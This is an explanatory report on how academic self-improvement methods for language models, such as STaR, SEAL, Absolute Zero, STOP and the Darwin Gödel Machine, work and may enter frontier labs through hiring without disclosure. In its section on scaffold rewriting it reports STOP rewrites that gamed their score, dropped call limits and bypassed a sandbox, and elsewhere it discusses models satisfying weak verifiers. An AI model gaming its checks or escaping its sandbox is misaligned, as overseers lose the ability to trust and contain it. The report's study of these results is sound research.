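# How Academic Self-Improvement Methods Enter Frontier AI Labs Out of Public View

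## Self-improvement methods, frontier labs and what absorption means

A self-improvement method is a procedure that uses a language model's own outputs to improve that model, its successor or the code around it. University groups have published many such methods, usually tested on small models. The companies that train the most capable models also want better training methods, and they can afford to run them at a far larger scale. One account is that these companies adopt published methods, hire the people who developed them, rework the methods, and then stop describing them in public. The main rival account is that company staff develop the same methods independently.

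In this report, a frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest general capability of the day. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) restricts the term to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but a fixed list quickly goes out of date.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, a program runs the model over an enormous amount of text. At each point the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. *Understanding AI* (2026), an online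 introduction, compares the process to a big loop that a computer program runs many times.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what somebody asks. It may answer a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, which is everything that follows pretraining, addresses this. One part is instruction tuning, which the Belfer Center defines as teaching a model to follow instructions using many examples of tasks and correct responses. People or machines have to supply those responses.

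Reinforcement learning removes that need. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring mechanism grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Good answers only have to be recognised, not written, and for some tasks a machine can recognise them by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing the last line of a calculation with an answer key. Such a mechanism is called a verifier, and training against it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

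The meaning of "verifier" varies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the term for checkers with some guarantee of soundness, such as a formal proof checker, and calls the rest "judges". But labs rely heavily on judges. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes language models that grade other models' outputs "at massive scale" to filter training data and mark solutions. For simplicity, this report uses "verifier" for any program, answer key or model that judges whether an output is correct, though some are easier to fool than others.

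Data preparation, pretraining, post-training and the tests along the way make up a lab's training pipeline. A finished model does nothing until other code calls it. That code is the scaffold, which many authors call the "harness". It includes the model's standing instructions, the tools it may use, its memory, and the rules for when to continue and when to stop. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a model that answers once and stops is not an agent, but the same model running in a loop with tools and memory is. Unlike weights, a scaffold is ordinary text and code that a person or the agent running inside it can read and edit, which matters for self-improvement.

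### Two activities under one name

A lab might start with 10,000 school mathematics problems and an answer key. A model writes four worked solutions to each problem, 40,000 in all, and a short program keeps those whose final number matches the key. If three in ten do, the lab has 12,000 worked solutions that no person had to write. It trains the model on them and repeats the process with the improved model, which produces more correct solutions. STaR, which Chen and colleagues treat as a seminal work in this line of research, follows roughly this pattern.

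This is self-improving training, but it doesn't require the model to know anything about AI research. A person chose the problems, set the number of attempts, wrote the filter and decided when to stop. A model that couldn't write working code could still get better at arithmetic this way. So a lab can do a lot of self-improving training without automating any research.

An AI agent with access to the lab's computers could also be given the job of making the training run reach the same test score in less time. The agent reads the training code, identifies a routine that may be wasting memory, rewrites it, launches a trial, and keeps or discards the change. This is automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems for the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. The agent contributes code and decisions, and its text need not enter any model's training data. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve,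 a coding agent for improving algorithms, is a real example. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that these algorithms include ones used to train the models AlphaEvolve runs on.

The two activities overlap when the agent's task is to improve the training method itself. For example, someone asks the agent whether eight attempts per problem work better than four, whether to drop problems the model always gets right, or whether to discard solutions that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. The agent tests the variants and returns a better method. Chen and colleagues say that automated research could, in the limit, optimise all the other kinds of self-improvement without help.

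A milder form of this already happens. At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, a frontier lab employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. Each environment is a task with a way to score attempts at it. A person decided that the lab needed environments, AI tools built them, and future models were to train on them.

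Lab staff do not always distinguish self-improving training from recursive self-improvement. Transformer reports that at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", meaning that one model helps generate training data for the next. By the distinction above, this is self-improving training, and people may well have designed every step. But Bubeck's usage has some support in the literature. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives "better code and designs" for the next generation as the narrowest sense of recursive self-improvement, but also includes data-driven improvement as a mechanism. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a still broader definition, requiring only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised version from then on.

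Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ so much that two labs could both train on their models' checked answers every day and make opposite but truthful claims about whether they are doing it. To find out what a lab is doing, an outsider has to ask which model outputs it uses, where it uses them, and who decided this.

### From partial automation to recursive self-improvement

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published fairly clear definitions of both ends of the range on 30 November 2026. Its *Technical primer* defines "AI R&D automation" as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, and recursive self-improvement as the full automation of that process, with no human intervention, so anything less is partial automation. Toner and colleagues set a lower minimum, counting any use of AI that speeds up AI research, including a coding assistant that finds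 a bug for a human engineer.

Frontier labs are well into partial self-improvement. Their AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but AISI adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, while humans direct the experiments.

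The amount of work AI systems do matters, but an agent might do nine tenths of a lab's engineering without making the next agent any better at research than itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that rising AI participation does not demonstrate a recursive process, whose defining feature is that gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up a similar distinction that Roman Yampolskiy drew in 2015. "Weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, while the "strong" kind improves the ability to improve.

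The arithmetic example is weak self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense. The filter, the problems and the rule for keeping solutions stay the same however many rounds the lab runs, and the gains shrink as the model learns what it can from the problems. The example is barely on AISI's range, because the lab has delegated no research to AI. If an agent chose the problems and rewrote the filter, the same method would be part of partially automated R&D. If AI systems also decided to work on this method, judged the outcome and started the next round without anyone intervening, it would be part of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. A published training method's place on the range therefore depends on whether people or AI systems run it in a given lab.

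Most of the open literature is near the human end. Chen and colleagues find that in nearly all the papers they surveyed, a machine produces the improvement signal while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. They caution that they can see practice inside frontier labs only through what the labs publish, so their survey has the least evidence about the most advanced work.

### What absorption means

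Absorption is the process by which a published method enters a lab's private training pipeline, whether or not the lab says so. The full process has four steps.

1. **Publication.** A research group releases a paper, often with code, that shows a method working on a small model.
2. **Hiring.** An author takes a job at a frontier lab and brings tacit knowledge, the know-how that a paper does not convey, such as which settings ruined the training run and which verifiers the model learned to fool.
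3. **Reworking at scale.** Lab engineers adapt the method to a much larger model, other data and other verifiers, until the code may have little in common with the original.
4. **Disappearance from the public record.** The lab releases models that the method helped to train and either does not mention it or covers it with a phrase as general as "reinforcement learning".

Some of these steps are much easier for an outsider to follow than others. The paper is public, and a change of employer usually leaves some trace, but the reworking happens on private computers. The disappearance is hard to interpret, because a lab that says nothing about a method may be using it in every training run, may have tried it and dropped it, or may never have looked at it. The silence also isn't limited to methods from universities. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, recalls that the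 big labs regularly published how they did their work until around GPT-4 and then treated it as a trade secret, with Microsoft's 109-page report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model as a recent exception. If labs say little about any of their training, a missing citation is weak evidence that they took a particular idea from a particular paper.

Lab researchers can read a paper without absorbing its method, since they may never use it. If they build the method into the pipeline without hiring anyone who worked on it, the lab has still absorbed it, but without its developers' tacit knowledge, and outsiders have one fewer trace to find.

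Independent invention is harder to rule out. Training a model on its own answers that pass a check is not an obscure idea, and a lab with a capable model, a large stock of problems and an answer key has good reason to try it. Two teams with the same tools and the same problem will often arrive at similar procedures. A resemblance between a university method and a lab's later practice is therefore weak evidence that one came from the other. An author's move to the lab strengthens that evidence only somewhat, because labs hire people whose interests match work already under way.

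Copying a rival's model through its outputs is also different from absorption. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers behaviour, so the copier may end up with a model that solves the same problems but have no idea how the original learned to solve them. In absorption, a lab takes the procedure itself from the open literature. Labs also distil their own models into cheaper ones. One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to do this while holding back the original, partly because releasing it "risks distillation" by others.

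### Who outside a lab can know, and when it matters

When a university group publishes a self-improvement method and a frontier lab makes it a regular part of its training, it is hard for anyone outside the lab to tell. Former staff may know but still be bound by confidentiality. The university group may think it recognises its method in a product announcement and be wrong. Testing the model provides limited evidence, since many training methods could produce a high score in mathematics.

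Sometimes outsiders have no model to test, because labs often begin internal deployment, the use of a model within the company, before public release and may never release the model. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The sample is small and 182 people were invited, so the figure shows little more than that this expectation is common among people close to the work. Of the 20 who had a clear view on whether labs would keep research-capable models internal, half said they would and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping models internal was competitive advantage, which is just as much a reason to keep a training method internal.

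That leaves outside assessors: the government institutes, independent evaluators and researchers who judge a lab's risks without being part of it. If a lab lets them in, they can learn things that its publications don't reveal, but they may not be free to share them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a description that closely fits a training method that works.

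A lab's undisclosed use of a published method often matters little for safety. If the method makes a model better at algebra and the lab releases the model, outsiders can measure the improvement, and the loss is mainly one of credit. Not knowing about the method matters more when it leaves something in the model that ordinary tests miss, such as a habit of satisfying a weak verifier without doing the task, or when the lab uses the improved model internally first. Toner and colleagues warn of a widening gap between the systems the public can see and those inside companies, and AISI warns of progress that outruns the ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards. Forecasters who rely on the published small-scale results will underestimate the gap between public and internal systems if they don't know that a lab has scaled the method up and handed its tuning to agents.

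Policy discussion has so far focused on the automation of research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes that companies report how far they have automated research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide research spending and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. A lab could report all of this accurately without mentioning a self-improvement method central to its training pipeline, as long as people ran the method.

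## How the published small-scale methods work

A model's output can go back into the system that produced it at several points. It can become training text, as in the school mathematics example. It can also supply the settings for a training run, the problems the model practises on, or the code that surrounds the model. Researchers have published at least one method for each, in enough detail to show what a lab would need to use it.

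### Training on checked reasoning

Language models answer hard questions more accurately when they write out intermediate steps first. Researchers knew this by early 2022, but training a model to do it took many examples of reasoning written by people. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had the model write the examples instead. Its authors were at Stanford, and Wu was also at Google Research, so even this early method came partly from a company.

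They started with GPT-J (a freely available model with 6 billion parameters), thousands of questions with known answers but no reasoning, and about ten questions with reasoning that people had written. With invented numbers, one round on 1,000 questions goes like this:

1. A program puts the ten worked examples in front of each question, and the model writes a reasoning trace followed by an answer. 300 of the answers match the key.
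2. The program goes back to the 700 failures, marks the correct answer in the question as a hint, and asks for reasoning again. This time 100 traces end on the correct answer.
3. The program deletes the hint from those 100 and adds them to the 300, which makes 400 traces for training. The other 600 questions contribute nothing.
4. A training run fine-tunes the original model on the 400 traces, and the resulting model attempts all 1,000 questions in the next round.

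Fine-tuning means further training on a small, specific dataset. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model, which reduces overfitting, and the rounds continue until the score stops rising.

Without the hints, the model trains only on questions it can already solve, and the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues found that retrying with hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 72.5%. It barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, which went from 10.1% to 10.7%.

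Keeping the successes and discarding the rest looks like a crude trick, but it approximates a standard reinforcement learning objective. Write xᵢ for question i and yᵢ for its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ for the reasoning and answer that the model M generates. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of correct answers:

J(M) = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

Here 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and E averages over all the traces the model might produce. A model with a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly has J = 300.

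To increase J, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights. The right-or-wrong mark has no useful gradient of its own. But each expectation is a sum, over possible traces, of the trace's probability times its mark, and only the probability depends on the weights. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, which turns the sum back into an average over traces that the model generates:

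∇J(M) = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

This is a policy gradient. A wrong answer multiplies its trace's term by zero, which removes that trace from the sum. A right answer leaves ∇ log p, the adjustment that ordinary training makes to raise the probability of a text. Discarding failures and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore a rough estimate of the gradient. It is rough because STaR uses the model's most likely trace for each question instead of sampling widely, and takes many training steps on the same batch. The 100 hinted traces fit the formula less well because the model was given the answer when it produced them, and the formula is for traces produced without it.

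The mark in the formula depends only on the answer, so bad reasoning can earn full credit. One CommonsenseQA question says that Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France and asks where he might be. The answer marked correct is "train station". Given that answer as a hint, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and that the answer was therefore the train station. The reasoning supports the airport, but the final letter matches the key, so a STaR filter would accept the trace. Once the program removed the hint, the training example would show a model arguing for one option and choosing another.

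Lucky guesses let through more bad reasoning. Suppose the 1,000 questions each have five options, and the model either knows the answer or picks at random. It needs to know only 125 answers to get 300 right, because it would guess about 175 of the other 875 correctly. More than half of the unhinted traces would then contain reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer. Real models don't simply know or guess, but Zelikman and colleagues list high chance scores as a limitation, and filtering out bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem. They also tried making the model's sampling more random to collect more correct answers, but this let in more bad reasoning, and on addition problems the model's written working gradually became nonsense.

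The results were good for their time. GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% when trained to answer directly and 73.0% for a version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without reasoning. It still got nearly nine in ten GSM8K problems wrong. The method also requires a model that can already solve enough of the problems. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produced too few correct answers to get started, even on arithmetic.

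STaR can only use questions that come with answers. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a follow-up by Zelikman and others, trains on general web text instead. As *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) explains, the model generates a short internal "thought" after every token to improve its predictions of the text that follows. Those predictions can be checked against the text itself, so no separate answers are needed. This improved performance on reasoning tasks, but generating a thought for every token adds computation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* therefore trains the model in stages until it can predict text without generating thoughts.

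### Writing the training data and the update instructions

In STaR, people decide what a training example looks like and how the training run uses it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model make some of these decisions. In their method, SEAL, developed at MIT, the model writes a "self-edit", a piece of text containing its own training data, training settings, or both.

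Their main experiment used passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The researchers wanted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to absorb a passage into its weights and later answer questions about it without seeing it. Fine-tuning on the passage alone barely helped, raising accuracy from 32.7% to 33.5%. So they had the model first write a list of the passage's implications, much as a student might turn a textbook chapter into notes, and then trained it on the list.

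SEAL has two loops. The inner loop tests one self-edit, SE, written by a model with weights θ. A short fine-tuning run trains a copy of the model on SE, producing new weights θ′ = SFT(θ, SE). To save compute, the run adjusts only a small set of added weights. The copy then answers questions about the passage, and its accuracy determines the reward for SE. The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edits that led to accurate copies.

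Zweiger and colleagues tried two common reinforcement learning algorithms for the outer loop, but training was unstable, so they settled on a method much closer to STaR. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages and was then fine-tuned on the best one for each passage. After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% using implications the same model wrote before any reinforcement learning and 46.3% using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. When the researchers trained on 200 passages at once, SEAL reached 43.8%, while training on GPT-4.1's implications gave 39.4%.

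These gains look less impressive beside results in an appendix, where two changes to the prompt each beat the headline result without reinforcement learning. Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing implications, gave 49.4%, and asking for a *long* list of implications gave 49.3%. Two rounds of SEAL raised accuracy to 55.6% with the rewriting prompt, but added only 2.5 points with the long-list prompt. Much of what the outer loop taught the model in the main experiment may have been to write more.

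The reward is also slow to compute. Grading one self-edit requires training and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds even at this size, compared with a tiny fraction of a second to check an answer against a key. The researchers repeated each of these tests three times to reduce noise, so one round took 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 fine-tuning runs, or about six hours on two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

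In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, chose its own training settings for puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The researchers selected eight puzzles that a small model could solve with the right settings, and the model proposed five configurations for each. After reinforcement learning, 29 of the 40 configurations worked (the reported success rate of 72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 before. Hand-designed settings worked every time. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to choose training settings, but it is weak evidence of the model's general ability on ARC.

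SEAL's most serious weakness for continual use is forgetting. When the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, though it didn't collapse. The sequence was only eight passages long, and nothing in the training rewarded retention. SEAL also needs ready-made questions for every passage, so it can't run on ordinary unlabelled text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself.

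A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to modify itself, including changes to its scaffold. Its experiments, like SEAL's, still restrict self-edits to training data and settings, because the wider range of options is too large to search easily.

### Setting its own problems

STaR and SEAL both run out of material when people stop supplying questions. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both invents the problems and solves them. The researchers were at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University.

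All the problems concern short Python programs. The model, acting as the proposer, might write a program that reverses a list and doubles every number in it, and choose [1, 2, 3] as the input. A code executor, ordinary software that runs programs, returns the output [6, 4, 2]. The model then acts as the solver on three kinds of problem. It can predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program produce the output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

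The executor lets the method work without an answer key. It runs each proposed program and rejects any that crash, call certain risky packages, or give a different output when run again. It then computes the correct answer and checks the solver's work. If the task is to find an input, it runs the program on the solver's suggestion and accepts any input that gives the right output. If the task is to write a program, the solver sees only half of the input-output pairs, so it can't pass by hard-coding those.

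The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, while the proposer's reward depends on how hard the problem is for the current model. The program has the solver attempt the problem several times and computes its success rate, s. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.75 if the solver is right twice and 0.125 if it is right seven times. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Badly formatted responses incur further penalties.

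The researchers seeded the process with a single program, which returns its input unchanged. They tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter model specialised for code rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the process had trained it only on code. Its final average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems from people. In mathematics alone, several models trained on human-written mathematics problems scored higher.

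The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The Qwen models had already been pretrained on large amounts of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on the choice of starting model. Gains rose with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family and much weaker at these tasks, gained only 3.2. It also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning and called an "uh-oh moment". The executor could not penalise this reasoning because it checks only values.

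Much of the later work has tried to extend beyond code. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several of these systems. R-Zero generates mathematics questions and rewards those the solver is uncertain about. Agent0 adds tools and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. SPICE takes both questions and reference answers from documents. A majority vote is easy to compute and works in any field with short answers, but it measures agreement, so a mistake the model makes consistently counts as the right answer.

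*G-Zero* (2026) uses no external check. One copy of the model proposes questions and hints, another learns to give, without the hint, the answer it would have given with it, and an internal signal measures how hard the question was and how informative the hint was. This lets a model train itself on open-ended writing and advice, but the training loop has no way to distinguish a helpful hint from a persuasive wrong one.

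*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) goes further than the other successors by removing human data from pretraining too. It starts with two models with random weights. One writes programs, a simple computer runs them to produce byte sequences, and the other learns to predict those sequences. The second model gets better at predicting natural data even though neither model sees any, and the improvement follows a predictable curve as compute increases. Cowsik and Dolev present this as a proof of concept. The model predicts bytes somewhat better, but it is still far from being able to answer questions.

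### Rewriting the scaffold

The remaining methods leave the weights alone and have a language model rewrite the scaffold instead.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short "improver". It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The step that makes the method recursive is to run the improver on its own source code:

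Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

L is the language model, which never changes. Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and û scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to a set of other tasks. In each round, the current improver uses L to search for a version of itself that scores higher on û.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on a difficult pattern-finding task rose over one to three rounds. The new improvers used search techniques such as keeping several promising solutions at once or exploring less as the budget ran out. One of them also worked on tasks it hadn't been optimised for. On 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, the original improver scored 21.2% and the new one scored 75.1%. Their scores differed by only 1.5 points on an assignment problem similar to scheduling.

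The same process lowered performance with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Average performance with GPT-3.5 fell, often because the model implemented a reasonable idea badly, and only 12% of runs produced an improvement of at least 3%. Since each version writes the next, one bad rewrite can harm later versions.

Some rewrites raised the score without doing the task. In one, the improver returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. Others dropped limits on how often they could call the language model. Of 10,000 trial rewrites with GPT-4, 0.42% removed or bypassed a sandbox (a restriction on what the code could do), usually with a comment about efficiency. A written warning did not reduce the rate. Zelikman and colleagues write that STOP isn't full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays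 the same. They also didn't think its scaffolds were better than those experts built by hand.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so the team from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI tested each change instead.

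The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration, the program picks an agent from an archive. A model reads the record of a task that the agent failed and writes a request for one new feature. The agent adds the feature to its own code, and the program tests the new agent on coding problems. Any new agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The program picks better agents more often, but every agent has some chance, so the search can return to an idea that looked poor at first.

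After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, scores rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in test runs using OpenAI's o3-mini. The changes were sensible engineering: the agent edited part of a file instead of replacing all of it, retried when an attempt produced no usable change, and had a model pick the best of several solutions.

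Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the modifications, so that improved agents never modified themselves, the best score on SWE-bench was 39.0%. When the program kept only the latest agent and no archive, the best score was 23.0%. The system therefore achieved 19 points of its 30-point gain even when the agent making the modifications never improved, and removing the archive lowered the score more than removing self-modification did.

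A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, mostly to test the agents. The best open hand-designed agent scored 51.0% on the same tasks. The improvements transferred to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on SWE-bench, where the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored only 1.2 points higher than the original with the same newer model. The design may also leak test information, because the model that diagnoses failures sees the benchmark's private tests. The researchers inspected the logs and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

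In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a human-written procedure decides what to improve, and the agents can't change it. That procedure was built for coding and works poorly elsewhere. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

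The strongest successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine is the "hyperagent", which puts the procedure for making improvements into the code that the agent can edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *Hyperagents*, did the work largely at Meta, some of them as interns. In coding, its gains were similar to those of the original Darwin Gödel Machine. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, it scored 71.0% on held-out papers, against 63.0% for an existing agent designed by people and 0% for the original system. The 0% overstates the gap, because the starting agent also scored 0%, and only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. When the researchers adapted the original system to the task by hand, it scored 59.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagent's 71.0%.

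Zhang and colleagues also moved hyperagents to a task they had never worked on, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes improvements and gave it 50 attempts to build a better grader. The version from the start of the experiment made essentially no progress, while versions that had evolved on other tasks made substantial progress. The evolved versions had developed general methods such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance. This is some evidence of a system improving its ability to improve, which would be a step towards what Yampolskiy considers the strong kind of self-improvement. But the weights, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents all stayed fixed, and the researchers say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

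### What a lab would need

| Method | Models tested | What scores the output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | GPT-J (6 billion parameters); GPT-2 failed | Answer key | One or two attempts per question, plus a fine-tuning run each round |
| SEAL | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-1B | Questions with known answers | A fine-tuning run for every self-edit tested |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 (3 to 14 billion), Llama-3.1-8B | Code executor | Several attempts at every problem |
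| STOP | GPT-4; GPT-3.5 and Mixtral got worse | A scoring function for each task | Many calls to a language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | Software tests | About $22,000 for a SWE-bench run |

STaR is the easiest method to adopt because labs already generate and check text in bulk. In the round of 1,000 questions, the model made 1,700 attempts, which yielded 400 training examples. STaR mainly needs many questions whose answers are hard to guess, which favours mathematics and code over multiple choice.

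Absolute Zero is attractive to a lab that has run out of training questions, or whose model can already answer most of them easily. It checks answers with a code executor, which is inexpensive to run and gives results that are hard to dispute. Toner and colleagues describe a lab employee who met a similar need by having AI tools build training environments. Versions that rely on majority votes or internal signals cover more subjects, but their checks are much weaker.

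SEAL in its published form is the hardest method to justify. It needed 15 fine-tuning runs for each example it kept, and each run would be expensive with a very large model. But a lab could skip the outer loop and keep the less expensive part, having a model rewrite documents before training on them. Results in the appendix suggest that this captures much of the benefit. An outsider looking for SEAL in a lab's pipeline might therefore find nothing that resembles it.

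Rewriting scaffolds requires no access to weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine did it with commercial models, and anyone who can pay for one can do the same, so a lab has less of an advantage here than with the training methods. Its advantage is early access to better models, which could matter a great deal because all of these methods depend on what the model can do at the start. GPT-2 was too weak for STaR, and GPT-3.5 was too weak for STOP. A university group with a weak model may abandon an idea that would have worked on a stronger one, and a lab that tries the same idea on its latest internal model would be the first to learn that it works.

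## How hiring carries methods into labs

A lab can download a paper on one of these methods, and often the code, for free, but hiring an author is expensive. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of pay in US industry earned about $1.9 million in 2021. Some offers have since been far higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). The researcher had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. Companies that pay this much presumably expect something from the researcher that they can't get from a paper.

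### What a paper leaves out

A lab that hires researchers also gains their tacit knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues' paper on SEAL, for example, reports that two common reinforcement learning algorithms made training unstable. The people who ran the experiments probably also know which settings they tried, how early the instability appeared and whether more computing power might have fixed it. A lab with plenty of computing power could use that knowledge to decide whether to try the algorithms again.

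Other failed experiments never reach a paper, since conferences reward positive results. Knowing about these failures can save a lab a lot of effort. Suppose a method has six settings, each with three plausible values, for a total of 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If the lab hires an author who knows the right values for four of the settings, only 3² = 9 combinations remain. The real saving is smaller, because no competent engineer would try all 729 and some values that suit a small model will be wrong for a large one. But when each trial is a training run on a large model, avoiding even a few could save enough money to cover the author's salary.

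Authors are also further along in their research than their papers show. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, takes submissions in the autumn and meets the following April or May. Many authors post their papers online sooner, but by the time a lab engineer reads one, its authors may have spent months on the next version. A lab that hires one of them can use that work before its competitors read about it in the follow-up paper.

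Hiring an author also keeps that person from joining a rival. Rivals can still read the paper, so this motive only makes sense if the person is worth more than the paper. Labs seem to believe this about their own staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind enforces noncompete clauses that bar some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. The field moves so fast that much of what a researcher knows may be out of date by the time the ban ends.

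The evidence that tacit knowledge matters in AI is mostly indirect. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes research programmes as dependent on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams. If so, one hire brings only part of what a team knows. The same article covers a lawsuit in which Apple alleges that OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. If Apple is right, know-how can reach a company before it hires the person who has it. University researchers usually have fewer secrets to protect than Apple engineers, so they can tell a new employer about a published method with much less legal risk.

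Another, more ordinary explanation for this hiring is that labs want good researchers and use papers to find them. A lab may then assign the author to other work. John Jumper and Jonas Adler helped develop AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. According to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Google later moved both of them for a time to a team working on AI coding, before they left for Anthropic. Google probably wanted their general ability on that team more than any particular method from the AlphaFold papers.

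### The routes into a lab

When a lab wants a specific method, the most useful hire is often a student or postdoc, because they tend to run the experiments. Their supervising professor may not remember why a certain run crashed, but can bring years of experience with related projects, including abandoned ones, and knows which students to recruit next.

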